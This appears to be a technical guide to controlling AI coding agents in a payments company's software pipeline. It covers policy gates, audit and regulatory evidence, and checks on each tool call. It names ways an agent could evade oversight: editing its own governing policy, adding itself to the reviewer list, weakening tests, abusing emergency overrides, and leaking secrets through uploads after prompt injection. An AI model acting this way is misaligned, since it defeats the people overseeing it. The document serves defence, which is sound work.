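Cedar's main advantage is formal analysis. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates policies into logical formulas that a solver can always decide. A team that rewrites its rules can check whether the new version permits any request that the old one denied. The check covers every possible request, and if there is such a request, the solver provides an example. A team using Rego has to rely mainly on tests, which cover only the requests that someone thought of. But Cedar's solver only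 compares rules with other rules, so it can't detect that `humanApproved` was true when it should have been false.

*Cedar* (2024), a paper from the language's developers, also reports that Cedar performs far better than Rego. Speed matters when an application checks permissions on every click, but much less at a gate that makes a few hundred decisions a day. Rego is probably the better fit for the payments gates, which have to compare lists of files and reviewers. Cedar suits permission checks, such as which tools an agent may use.

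### Where to put the gates

The company can use the merge gate to keep a bad change out of the main branch while Ada and Ben still remember it and before anyone builds on it. The rule about protected files belongs here as well as at deployment, because fixing a refused change at this point takes only a new commit. However, the gate can't check an image, because no builder has made one yet. It also can't stop code that runs before the merge, such as the pull request code that TanStack's workflow ran.

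A check at the start of the build can block an unapproved library before its code runs with access to the build's credentials. The builder can also be set not to sign an image that failed its tests. These checks have to be outside the repository's build instructions. In the Red Hat attack, the attacker pushed branches with a new release workflow, which would have bypassed any check in the old one.

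The deployment gate can use all the evidence, and it covers every image however it reached the registry, including one uploaded with a stolen password. It runs too late to protect secrets that a malicious library stole during the build. It also protects only the company's own machines, so a company that publishes packages needs another gate before publication. A company that can set up only one gate should probably still start with deployment, because that gate catches changes that bypassed the earlier steps.

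Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which can let an outside program accept or reject each request to start a container. Gatekeeper uses OPA to make these decisions, and adds reusable rule templates and regular checks of what is already running. Kyverno does a similar job with rules in the same file format as other Kubernetes settings, so teams don't have to learn Rego. It can also change a request, for example by replacing an image's label with its digest. CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026) announced in March that Kyverno had reached graduated status, the foundation's highest maturity level, which OPA already had.

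With either tool, administrators must decide what Kubernetes does when the policy service doesn't respond. If Kubernetes starts the image anyway, anyone who can crash the service can disable the policy check.

### Google's deployment gate

Google (2019) described a deployment gate called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg, the internal system that runs Google's services, starts more than four billion containers a week. BAB's main purpose is to stop an employee, or someone using an employee's account, from single-handedly accessing customers' data.

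Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how it works. Every service on Borg must have a policy, and changing the policy requires a review like any other code change. The default policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the image back to readable source code.
- That code is in a specified place in Google's main repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it.
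- Any settings supplied at deployment went through the same process.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Without it, an engineer could make a reviewed payments program send money to the wrong account by changing an unreviewed setting.

When someone submits a job, Borg's controller queries BAB to check whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller gives the job a certificate to prove its identity to other services. Otherwise Borg doesn't start the job, even if the person has permission to deploy. Tying the certificate to the check is a good design, because a program started another way would lack the credentials to read customers' data.

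BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day against the current policies. This finds jobs that started under older rules or through an emergency override. BAB then notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job.

The gate has exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or none, and other services need approval for either. Google uses other controls for some machine-learning code and fast-moving data analysis, where review before deployment is impractical. Google often lacks equivalent review of every change outside developers make to open-source code. A malicious library upgrade like the ones at TanStack could therefore meet the default policy if a Google engineer had approved importing it.

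Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first ran its policies in a trial mode that only logged violations. The operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so new projects now usually enforce their policies almost from the start. Their article moves between BAB and Binary Authorization, Google Cloud's related product for customers' containers, so it isn't always clear which one a lesson came from.

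Neither account reports how many deployments BAB has blocked or how often engineers override it, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The default policy also doesn't distinguish between human and agent authors. Now that AI generates most of Google's new code, BAB's value depends heavily on how carefully engineers read that code before approving it.

### How gates fail

A gate can make the wrong decision even when the policy engine works correctly. If the gate blocks an image only when the engine returns "false", an undefined result, an error or a lost connection lets the image through. The gate should block the image unless the engine explicitly returns "true".

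Status checks have a similar weakness. GitHub reports a job as successful if a condition in the workflow caused GitHub to skip it, and this satisfies a rule that requires the job. Suppose the payments company runs its policy job only after the tests succeed and makes the policy job its only required check. If the agent's change fails the tests, GitHub skips the policy job and the change can merge. The company can prevent this by requiring a final job that always runs and fails unless every other job actually succeeded. (If a file or branch filter skips the whole workflow, GitHub leaves the check pending and blocks the merge, which is safe but annoying.)

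OPA often works from a copy of the reference data, and a stale copy can also lead to wrong decisions. In an example from Open Policy Agent's *External Data*, a central server copies the data every five minutes and OPA fetches it every two, so a change can take up to seven minutes to arrive. If a thief takes over Ben's account and the company removes Ben from the list of reviewers, an approval from his account could still count during that time. OPA can instead fetch data when it makes each decision, but then a network failure may leave it unable to decide, and its built-in functions don't retry. A deployment can usually wait a few seconds, so fresh data is probably worth that risk if the gate blocks the deployment when it gets no answer.

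Even an up-to-date name can refer to the wrong person. If Ben leaves and a new employee gets the username "ben", that employee inherits Ben's right to approve. Cedar's security guide recommends permanent identifiers that nobody can reuse, which would also have prevented npm's renaming flaw.

Exceptions tend to outlive their reasons. Someone exempts an image from the builder check during an outage, the outage ends, and nobody removes the exemption. The company can store each exception as data with an owner, a reason, the image's exact digest and an expiry date, and have the rule compare the date with the clock:

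```
time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(exception.expires)
```

If someone leaves out the date, the comparison is undefined and the exception doesn't apply. A gate that checks only new deployments won't detect when an exception for a running image expires, so the company also needs a daily check like Google's.

An agent might also change the policy that governs it. If the merge gate reads its rules from the branch under review, the agent can delete the rule about protected files in the same pull request that violates it. The company should therefore keep the policy in a separate repository that the agent can't edit, have the gate read it from there, and require two people to approve changes to it.

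The reference data needs the same protection, since adding the agent's account to `human_reviewers` would defeat the policy without changing any rule. OPA accepts new data through an API, so the company must also keep the agent from reaching that API.

Attackers can also exploit programs that generate policies. Cedar's guide gives the example of a program that builds a rule by inserting text from a user. An attacker can supply text that ends the rule early and turns the rest into a comment, leaving a rule that permits anyone to do anything. An agent that can choose a service's name could do the same if the company inserts that name into its rules.

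### Tests, trial runs and overrides

Rego tests are rules too. As Styra's *Rego Cheat Sheet* shows, the keyword `with` replaces the real input with an invented one. If `good_change` holds the input for the agent's fix, these tests would have exposed the missing-file mistake:

```
test_good_change if {
    allow with input as good_change
}

test_missing_file_list if {
    broken := object.remove(good_change, ["changed_files"])
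    not allow with input as broken
}
```

Testing that a policy allows an acceptable change matters as much as testing that it denies a bad one, because a policy with a misspelled field might deny everything and still pass any test that expects a denial. Starting from an acceptable change and removing or altering one field at a time shows whether each condition has an effect. The company can also log the input, data and decision for each deployment, then rerun last month's cases whenever it changes the rules to check that only the intended decisions differ.

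In a trial run, the gate logs what it would have blocked but lets every change through. This shows how often real changes lack the expected evidence, which tests can't do. The log might show that an old service still builds on someone's laptop. Lees and Chuvakin advise customers to start with a trial run, then enforce build provenance and add further requirements one at a time. A trial run should have an end date because it blocks nothing.

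Even a well-tested gate will sometimes block an urgent fix. At Google, an engineer can override BAB in an emergency by giving a written justification. BAB logs the details with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. The override also lets engineers deploy if BAB itself fails.

The payments company could copy this, with the added restriction that only people can use the override. An agent told to get a fix into production might otherwise treat the override as one more way to finish the task. Each override should cover a single image and expire within a day or so, which gives someone time to review the code and deploy it normally.

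### Policies written by language models

Many companies already have their rules in ordinary English and would like a language model to translate them into code. Four papers from 2026 measured how well this works, but they counted different things as success.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that has a model split an English requirement into parts, write Rego from them and correct errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) compares a later version of the tool with a single prompt. In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models inferred policies from the code, comments and documentation of real projects without seeing the developers' own policies. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check Cedar policies against reference versions.

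| Study | Test set | What counted as success | Single prompt | With checks and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, earlier study | 389 requirements, Rego | Compiling; passing tests that the tool wrote | Not tested | 95.3% compiled; of those, 82.2% allowed what they should and 98.9% denied what they should |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, later study | 372 requirements, Rego | Compiling, passing a style check and passing both kinds of test | 15.3% | 50.3% |
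| Mostofa and colleagues | 228 projects, of which 100 used Rego and 53 Cedar | Agreeing with decisions that a different model expected | Not tested | Rego 76.3–80.2%; Cedar 82.0–86.5% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 tasks, Cedar | Permitting exactly the same requests as the reference policy | 66.0% | 89.0% |

The 98.9% figure is the least impressive because a policy that denied everything would score 100% on the same tests. The tool also derived its tests from its own interpretation of each requirement, so a misinterpretation could produce both a wrong rule and a test which that rule passes.

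In the later study, most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced no usable code for 295 of the 372 requirements. On the 77 for which both methods produced code, the success rates were 74.0% and 90.9%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also identified errors that a compiler can't catch. Models dropped conditions such as "for their team", and they gave a right meant for one person to everyone with the same role. The single prompt kept the ownership condition in two of the five requirements that mentioned ownership, though that sample is tiny. In the payments policy, the equivalent mistake would be leaving out the line that stops Ada from approving her own request.

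*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives another example. A model asked to let developers read project files might grant access to everything whose name starts with "project-" instead of only the "project-data" folder. A reviewer could easily miss the difference.

Mostofa and colleagues used different models to write the policies and the tests, but both models were given the same evidence and could misinterpret it in the same way. Some of the disagreements came from incorrect tests, since people who checked a sample of 390 tests judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct. The developers' own policies are also a poor baseline, because 40.6% to 55.7% of them failed their language's validation tool, although some of these may only use old syntax.

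The results from Vatsa and colleagues are the most informative because the solver compared policies over all possible requests. Before the model writes any rules, a reviewer approves small statements of what the requirements mean. The system uses these to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. For the payments service, the policy might have to allow the agent's fix if Ben has approved it and deny any image that no person approved. If a draft violates either limit, the solver returns a request that shows the violation and the model tries again.

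Even so, 22 of the 200 policies differed from the reference. The solver also can't detect a mistake in the approved statements or in the vocabulary they use. In one of the paper's examples, a band's members may download its tracks. If the schema records only that someone is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the tracks and every later check passes.

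A policy can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a model to turn an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, with some extra rules from an existing tool. On ordinary tasks, the resulting rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure how much of the written policy their rules covered, not whether agents could still do their work. A rule that blocked every change would have scored 100%. They warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too often.

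A model can still save the payments company time by writing a first draft. The security team should write the invented changes and their correct decisions before asking for the draft, and keep them out of the model's prompt, so that the tests don't repeat the model's mistakes in reading the rule. Someone who knows Rego should then compare each condition with the English rule, especially to find any the model left out.

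## Meeting audit and legal requirements

The payments company's customers, the card networks and possibly regulators will want evidence of how the company changes its software. They usually get that evidence through an auditor, who arrives months after the agent's fix went live and has to rely on records.

### What an auditor asks about a change

The two standards likely to apply are SOC 2 and PCI DSS. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, which card networks impose by contract on companies that handle card data.

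To meet CC8.1, SOC 2's general criterion on changes, a company has to authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement its changes in a way that meets its objectives. The criterion doesn't mention signatures or set a number of reviewers. The company describes its own controls and the auditor tests them, over a period of months for a "Type 2" report. A company can therefore fail by describing a stricter rule than it follows. If the payments company writes that a person reviews every change, the auditor may report a single merge by an exempted bot as an exception.

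PCI DSS 4.0.1 is more specific. For each change to a production system, requirement 6.5.1 calls for a reason and description, a record of the security impact, documented approval by an authorized person, security testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. If a company reviews code manually, requirement 6.2.3.1 also calls for a reviewer who knows secure coding and did not write the code, and for management approval before release. Ben's approval counts as the review if he knows secure coding, and as management approval only if he has the authority to give it.

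Under both standards, auditors ask about authorization, testing, traceability and separation of duties (no one person can both make a change and release it). Neither requirement mentions AI agents. The sensible reading is to count Ada and her agent as one party, as in two-party review, because she tells it what to do.

The company could assemble this evidence file for the agent's fix:

| Auditor's question | Record in the file | What the auditor should still check |
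|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the work, and why? | The task in which Ada asked the agent to fix the failing test | The task doesn't mention a library upgrade |
| Who approved the result? | Source provenance showing that Ben approved commit 41ab | Whether Ben had the authority, and whether he read the code |
| Could one person have released it alone? | The branch rules in force on Tuesday, and a list of who could override them | Whether anyone used an override |
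| Did it pass its tests? | Signed test results for commit 41ab | Whether the agent fixed the code or weakened the test |
| What is in the image? | Provenance linking image 9f2c to commit 41ab, and an SBOM | Whether the SBOM lists the new library version |
| Why did the gate allow it? | The logged policy version, input and decision | Whether the input was complete |
| Could the company have undone it? | The previous image's digest and the result of a practice rollback | Whether the previous image still passes the current policy |

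An auditor should work through such a file backwards, starting from the images running in production. The auditor computes the digest of one image, finds its provenance, follows the provenance to the commit, and then looks for the approval and the task. Starting from the list of tasks would miss the changes that matter most, because someone who slips code into production is unlikely to file a task for it.

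Auditors traditionally examine a sample, perhaps 25 changes out of several hundred. With signed, machine-readable records, a program can check every change, and the auditor can focus on whether the program works and whether its list of images is complete. This is probably the largest practical benefit of attestations in an audit.

The company also has to keep its records until the audit. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, but GitHub deletes build logs after 90 days by default. The company should copy the logs it needs into storage that neither its developers nor its agents can alter.

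### Self-attestations and signed attestations

The word "attestation" causes much confusion because it refers to both a company's written self-attestation and a builder's signed statement about one image. A program can check the signed statement in milliseconds, but a customer can check a self-attestation only by asking for evidence or sending an auditor, and the remedy for a false one is legal action.

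An electronic signature on a PDF doesn't make a self-attestation an artifact attestation, because the document still doesn't identify a particular image. The term is also confusing in PCI DSS, where the Attestation of Compliance is another written declaration.

Buyers can ask a supplier for both an executive's declaration that the company reviews its code and provenance for its software images. The declaration can be true even if an attacker has swapped an image, and accurate provenance doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. SLSA suggests that buyers write a SLSA level into the contract or require certification by a trusted outside auditor.

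### US federal rules since 2021

US federal policy relied mainly on self-attestation. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which aimed to make federal agencies buy software from producers with secure development practices. NIST described those practices in its Secure Software Development Framework. In 2022, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to collect a self-attestation from software producers, and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a standard form for it in 2024.

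An executive declared on the form that the company built its software in secure environments, checked it for vulnerabilities, and kept provenance for its code and components as far as feasible. The company didn't have to attach the provenance.

President Biden's January 2025 Executive Order 14144 would have narrowed that gap. It called for procurement rules requiring sellers to submit machine-readable self-attestations, with supporting evidence, for CISA to check. President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed those provisions in June 2025 but kept NIST working on its guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took the removal as a sign that the new administration disfavored the form.

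The requirement ended on January 23, 2026, when OMB director Vought (2026) rescinded the 2022 memorandum and its 2023 companion in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He argued that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a single government-wide approach.

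The memorandum didn't revoke Executive Order 14028, and agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their own risks. They may continue to use the form and may require an SBOM by contract. If they do so for a cloud platform, Vought tells them to ask for an SBOM of the running production environment. That is a good choice, since an inventory of the source repository wouldn't reveal an image that someone had swapped.

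Sellers therefore have no single federal form to complete, but a customer may still ask for one. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for sellers. A company that has already signed the form may still be liable if it knowingly made a false statement.

Vought's criticism has some merit, because a form about general practices is weak evidence about any particular release. But the four-paragraph memorandum gives no data on whether the form improved security, and it doesn't require stronger evidence in its place. Under the new policy, agencies may ask for signed provenance, but they may also ask for nothing beyond marketing material if they judge the risk to be low.

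### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, and apply to products already on the market by then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward. The reporting duty applies to those products even without modification.

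A payments service that runs only on the company's own servers probably isn't a product under the act. A payment app or card terminal would be one, together with any remote processing it needs to function.

Several of the duties concern how a manufacturer changes its software:

- It must draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. The library that Ada's agent upgraded should be on it, but other libraries which that one brings in may not be.
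- It must test and review the product's security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Where technically feasible, it must release security fixes separately from new features, so an agent that bundles the two creates a legal problem as well as a harder review.
- It must distribute updates securely and protect programs against unauthorized modification.
- It must document its production process and how it validated that process, and keep the documentation for ten years or the product's support period, whichever is longer.

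Breaking the essential requirements can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The essential requirements and the list of required documentation do not mention code signing or build provenance. Signing is the obvious way to distribute updates securely, and provenance would be good evidence about the production process, but a manufacturer may choose other means. Technical standards supporting the act could be more specific. For many products, manufacturers can declare on their own responsibility that they comply. This is also a self-attestation, but it has much stronger enforcement than the American form did, because authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines.

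### The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for a coding agent only if the agent counts as a "high-risk" system. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and on the deployer, which uses it.

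| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

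artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring after the system is on the market. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulated records.

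None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amendment that postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of the four articles.

These duties govern high-risk systems in use and do not automatically apply to a coding agent. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about development tools, even though their employer would benefit from a broader reading. If the payments company ran a credit-scoring model, it would have to keep the model's logs and have people oversee its use, but the articles wouldn't require it to log the session in which an agent edited the model's code.

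A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A large rewrite by an agent could be such a change, so the company should have a person decide whether each release counts as one.

### Machine-readable evidence in FedRAMP 20x

The US government's cloud security program, FedRAMP, has gone furthest in asking for machine-readable evidence. Cloud services need its certification for many federal uses. Its older path, Rev5, relies on long documents that describe each control. The newer path, 20x, uses "key security indicators", short statements of what a provider should achieve. In its 2025 proposal for these indicators, *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP asked for packages of machine-readable information backed by evidence, with automated validation whenever possible.

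20x is no longer only a pilot. In June 2026, FedRAMP released consolidated rules for both 20x and Rev5, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes them mandatory for everyone from January 1, 2027. On November 2, FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, the third of four increasingly strict classes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, FedRAMP will stop taking Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028.

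Where a rule comes with a data format, providers must generally supply matching JSON (a common text format for structured data). FedRAMP (2026) asks them to document how they implemented each relevant requirement, how they validate it and what an assessor found. Schellman, a firm that does these assessments, calls this documentation the biggest bottleneck for most providers moving from Rev5. A company with a SOC 2 report can use it to enter at Class A, the lowest class.

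FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) lists four indicators. The payments company could produce evidence for all of them from records it already has, but a check on each could also pass when something was wrong:

| Indicator | Evidence from the payments service | How the check could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The provider logs and monitors changes | A log entry for every deployment | The log includes a malicious change that nobody investigated |
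| It redeploys from version control, wherever reasonable, instead of editing live systems | Provenance that links every running image to a commit | The malicious code is in the commit |
| It persistently reviews whether its change procedures work | Regular reviews of overrides and failed changes | The reviewers confirm that a procedure exists but never test it |
| It automates testing and validation throughout deployment | Test and gate results for every image | The tests are weak, or an agent weakened them |

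None of the four indicators mentions signatures, provenance or human review. FedRAMP links each indicator to related controls in NIST's general catalog, but links none to CM-14, which covers signed components. So the indicators don't require attestations, though a provider can use them as evidence.

### Passing checks and being secure

The last column of that table lists the main objection to automated evidence. A company that needs a passing result has a reason to choose easy checks, and people may stop looking at the system itself once a program produces the evidence. Agents make this worse because they may change whatever a check measures in order to pass it. Vought made a similar complaint about the paper form, so the problem predates automation.

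FedRAMP has someone examine the checks as well as their results. During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required an independent assessor or FedRAMP itself to assess the provider's validation processes, and the provider had to include the findings without modification. The provider also had to repeat its validation at least every three months for things that a machine can't check. The 2026 rules still call for assessment information alongside the provider's own. An assessor who reads the payments company's policy code might notice that the gate allows images when the list of changed files is missing, a flaw that passing results would not reveal.

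This reply answers part of the objection. Automated checks that cover every change all year are better evidence than a few screenshots collected before an annual audit, because a company can choose screenshots that favor it. But an assessor can approve a sound process that still misses a new kind of attack. The malicious TanStack releases would have counted as successes in a report on how many packages had valid provenance.

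Companies can make the evidence more convincing by including attempts to break the rules. Once a month, the payments company could try to deploy three harmless images: one that nobody had reviewed, one built on a laptop and one missing its list of changed files. The evidence file would then show that the gate refused all three. An auditor could also ask to choose the next attempt.

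## Authorizing an agent's actions before they run

The merge and deployment gates check a finished change. Before the agent finishes, it may read a password file, install a library or send data to an outside service, and rejecting its pull request later does not undo those actions. To control them, the payments company has to check each one before it happens.

The harness can check an agent's action before it runs because the model only produces text. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the harness makes the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends checking between these two steps, because hidden instructions in a file can lead a model to ignore a prohibition in its prompt.

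The check can run in a hook, which is code that the harness runs after the model picks a tool and before the tool runs. *Secure Agents* reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Agents SDK both support hooks. It recommends them over a separate policy server, which often returns only an error code and leaves the agent to guess what it did wrong. The alternative is a gateway, a server between the agent and its remote tools. A gateway applies the same rules to every agent, whichever harness it runs in, and a company can make it return reasons for a refusal too. The payments company probably needs hooks for local tools, such as the file editor, and a gateway for shared services.

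### How AgentCore Policy decides

Amazon's AgentCore Policy is a gateway check that uses the Cedar language. In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, an agent asks to refund $450 on an order:

1. The gateway receives the tool call with a signed token. The token identifies a user and carries claims about them, such as a role.
2. The gateway turns these into a Cedar request. The principal is the user, the action is the refund tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the arguments, including the amount. The token's claims become tags on the principal.
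3. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns its decision.
4. The gateway passes the call to the tool or refuses it, and logs the decision.

The company's login service signed the claims, including the user's role, so the model can't alter them and a rule can rely on them. The model wrote the arguments itself, including the amount, so the rule has to limit that amount.

Even a short rule can be slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that should allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, and testing the rule with a $500 refund would have found it.

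The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always refuse, so the model doesn't try them. A company can have AgentCore log its decisions for a while before enforcing them, as in the trial runs described earlier.

### Who delegated what to the agent

Many companies would give the agent a service account, which is a login meant for a program instead of a person. The account usually has every permission the program might need. This is tolerable for an ordinary program, because its code determines how it uses those permissions. An agent chooses its own actions, and AWS advises companies to assume that it can do anything its permissions allow. If the payments agent's account can write to every repository, the agent can change the refund code even when it was only asked to correct the documentation.

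AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat agent that serves both a sales and a finance department. If the agent used a service account, its own code would have to filter out the other department's records, and one bug or injected instruction could expose all of them. In AWS's design, the agent's account has no access to the customer database. The agent exchanges the user's signed token for credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to the records of the user's department. AWS's document search can't enforce the same limit, so the agent's code still filters those results.

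Passing on Ada's identity isn't enough for a coding agent, because Ada can reach far more than a failing test requires. The company's task system could issue a signed token with these facts when she assigns the work:

| Fact | In the payments task | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ada | The agent using access that Ada doesn't have |
| Task | PAY-4127 | Permission for one task carrying over to another |
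| Scope | The payments repository and the branch `agent/PAY-4127` | Changes anywhere else |
| Expiry | One hour after Ada assigns the task | A leaked or forgotten token working next week |

The token should also name the agent, since AgentCore's principal here is Ada. The company also has to set up the gateway to accept tokens that follow OAuth, a common standard for delegated access. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a gateway that uses Amazon's IAM logins gives the rules only the caller's identifier, without tags.

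The company's first rule covers a single call. It lets the agent push a commit only where the task allows (the gateway's long identifier is shortened):

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Repo___push_commit",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent") && principal.hasTag("task") &&
  principal.hasTag("repository") && principal.hasTag("branch") &&
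  principal.getTag("agent") == "payments-agent" &&
  principal.getTag("task") == context.input.task &&
  principal.getTag("repository") == context.input.repository &&
  principal.getTag("branch") == context.input.branch
};
```

The last three lines compare what the model wrote with what the task system signed. A push to the main branch or to another team's repository fails the comparison. If a claim is missing, Cedar refuses the call. The rule accepts any user, so the task system has to confirm that Ada may assign work on this repository before it issues the token. The rule doesn't check expiry either, because the service that validates the token should reject an expired one first.

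### Allowed calls in a forbidden order

Suppose the agent is allowed to read the password for the card processor's test system because the refund test needs it. The agent is also allowed to upload a log file to a library's developers when it reports a bug. Both permissions are reasonable, but an agent that reads the password and then uploads a log might send the password with it.

Cedar can't distinguish this upload from a harmless one, because it evaluates each request on its own. The company could forbid all uploads, but it would lose the bug reports. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules that can also refer to the agent's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). AgentCore supports Dogwood. For each session, it records a "request" event when it authorizes a call, a "response" when the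 tool succeeds, and an "error" when the tool fails or a rule blocks the call.

The company's second rule covers a sequence. It follows the patterns in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Web___upload_file",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Vault___read_secret"::request{
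      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

With ordinary rules that permit each tool on its own, the decisions are:

| Calls in one session | Decision on the upload |
|---|---|
| Upload a log | Allow |
| Upload a log, then read the password | Allow |
| Read the password, then upload a log | Deny |

The rule needs to check for a `request` because AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes. A rule that checked for responses would leave a brief gap in which the agent had the password and could still upload. InfoQ gives a similar example with a $5,000 limit on transfers. If an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while one that adds up requests stops the third. Agents often make calls in parallel, so a rule that works when calls are tested one at a time may fail in use.

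Dogwood can also require that a particular step happen before an action. One of AWS's rules allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up in the same session. The payments company could use this pattern for library upgrades, allowing an installation only if a provenance checker had approved that exact package and version within the past hour. This would be more reliable than leaving the check to the agent, since the assistants in Shan's trials almost never checked.

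According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, an AgentCore rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The caller supplies the session ID, so the harness should set it itself and keep it the same for the whole task. AgentCore's counting rules are unsuitable for two-party review because they count events, not people, so two approvals from Ben would satisfy a rule that requires two.

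According to InfoQ, rules about past events can take longer to check as the log grows, and Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on them. AgentCore measures the time spent on these rules, but AWS's documentation doesn't give typical times. A company that wants to run Dogwood itself would have to build a trustworthy event log and couldn't use the published interpreter, which AWS intends only for testing.

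### Following the data

The upload rule is blunt, because after one look at the password the agent can't upload anything for a day, even a file that has nothing to do with it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a system developed largely at Google DeepMind, follow the data instead of the calls. Tether gives every file a label and keeps another for whatever the agent has read into its working memory. In their example policy, the confidentiality levels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write L(f) for the label of file f and M for the label of the agent's memory. Slightly simplified, the main rules are:

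| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read f | M becomes the higher of M and L(f) |
| Write to f from memory | L(f) becomes the higher of L(f) and M |
| Copy f to g | L(g) becomes L(f), or the label of g's folder if that is higher |
| Upload f to an outside site | Allowed only if both M and L(f) are Public |

Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the report was labeled Sensitive when the inventory was copied over it. Tether carries this label through any number of intermediate files, and the agent can still upload an unrelated public file. A rule over past events would have to list each copying step, so it could track only a fixed number of steps.

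Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system to learn what it does. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds any outgoing network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. Sistla and colleagues also produced computer-checked proofs of seven properties of their policy. One is that Secret data never reaches an outside host, however many steps the agent takes. The proofs assume that Tether interprets the system calls correctly. When the team had an agent attack an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded, and the rate fell to zero as they fixed the gaps.

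The main test of Tether replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic software and system-administration tasks. The agent did only its assigned task in some runs and also pursued a harmful one in others. The same 24 rules covered every task, with labels and permitted sites adjusted to each task's description. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs. It also interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7% (2.3% in one collection and 5.0% in the other).

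Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model reviews commands. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's policy as text, it interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught only 89.2% of the harmful ones.

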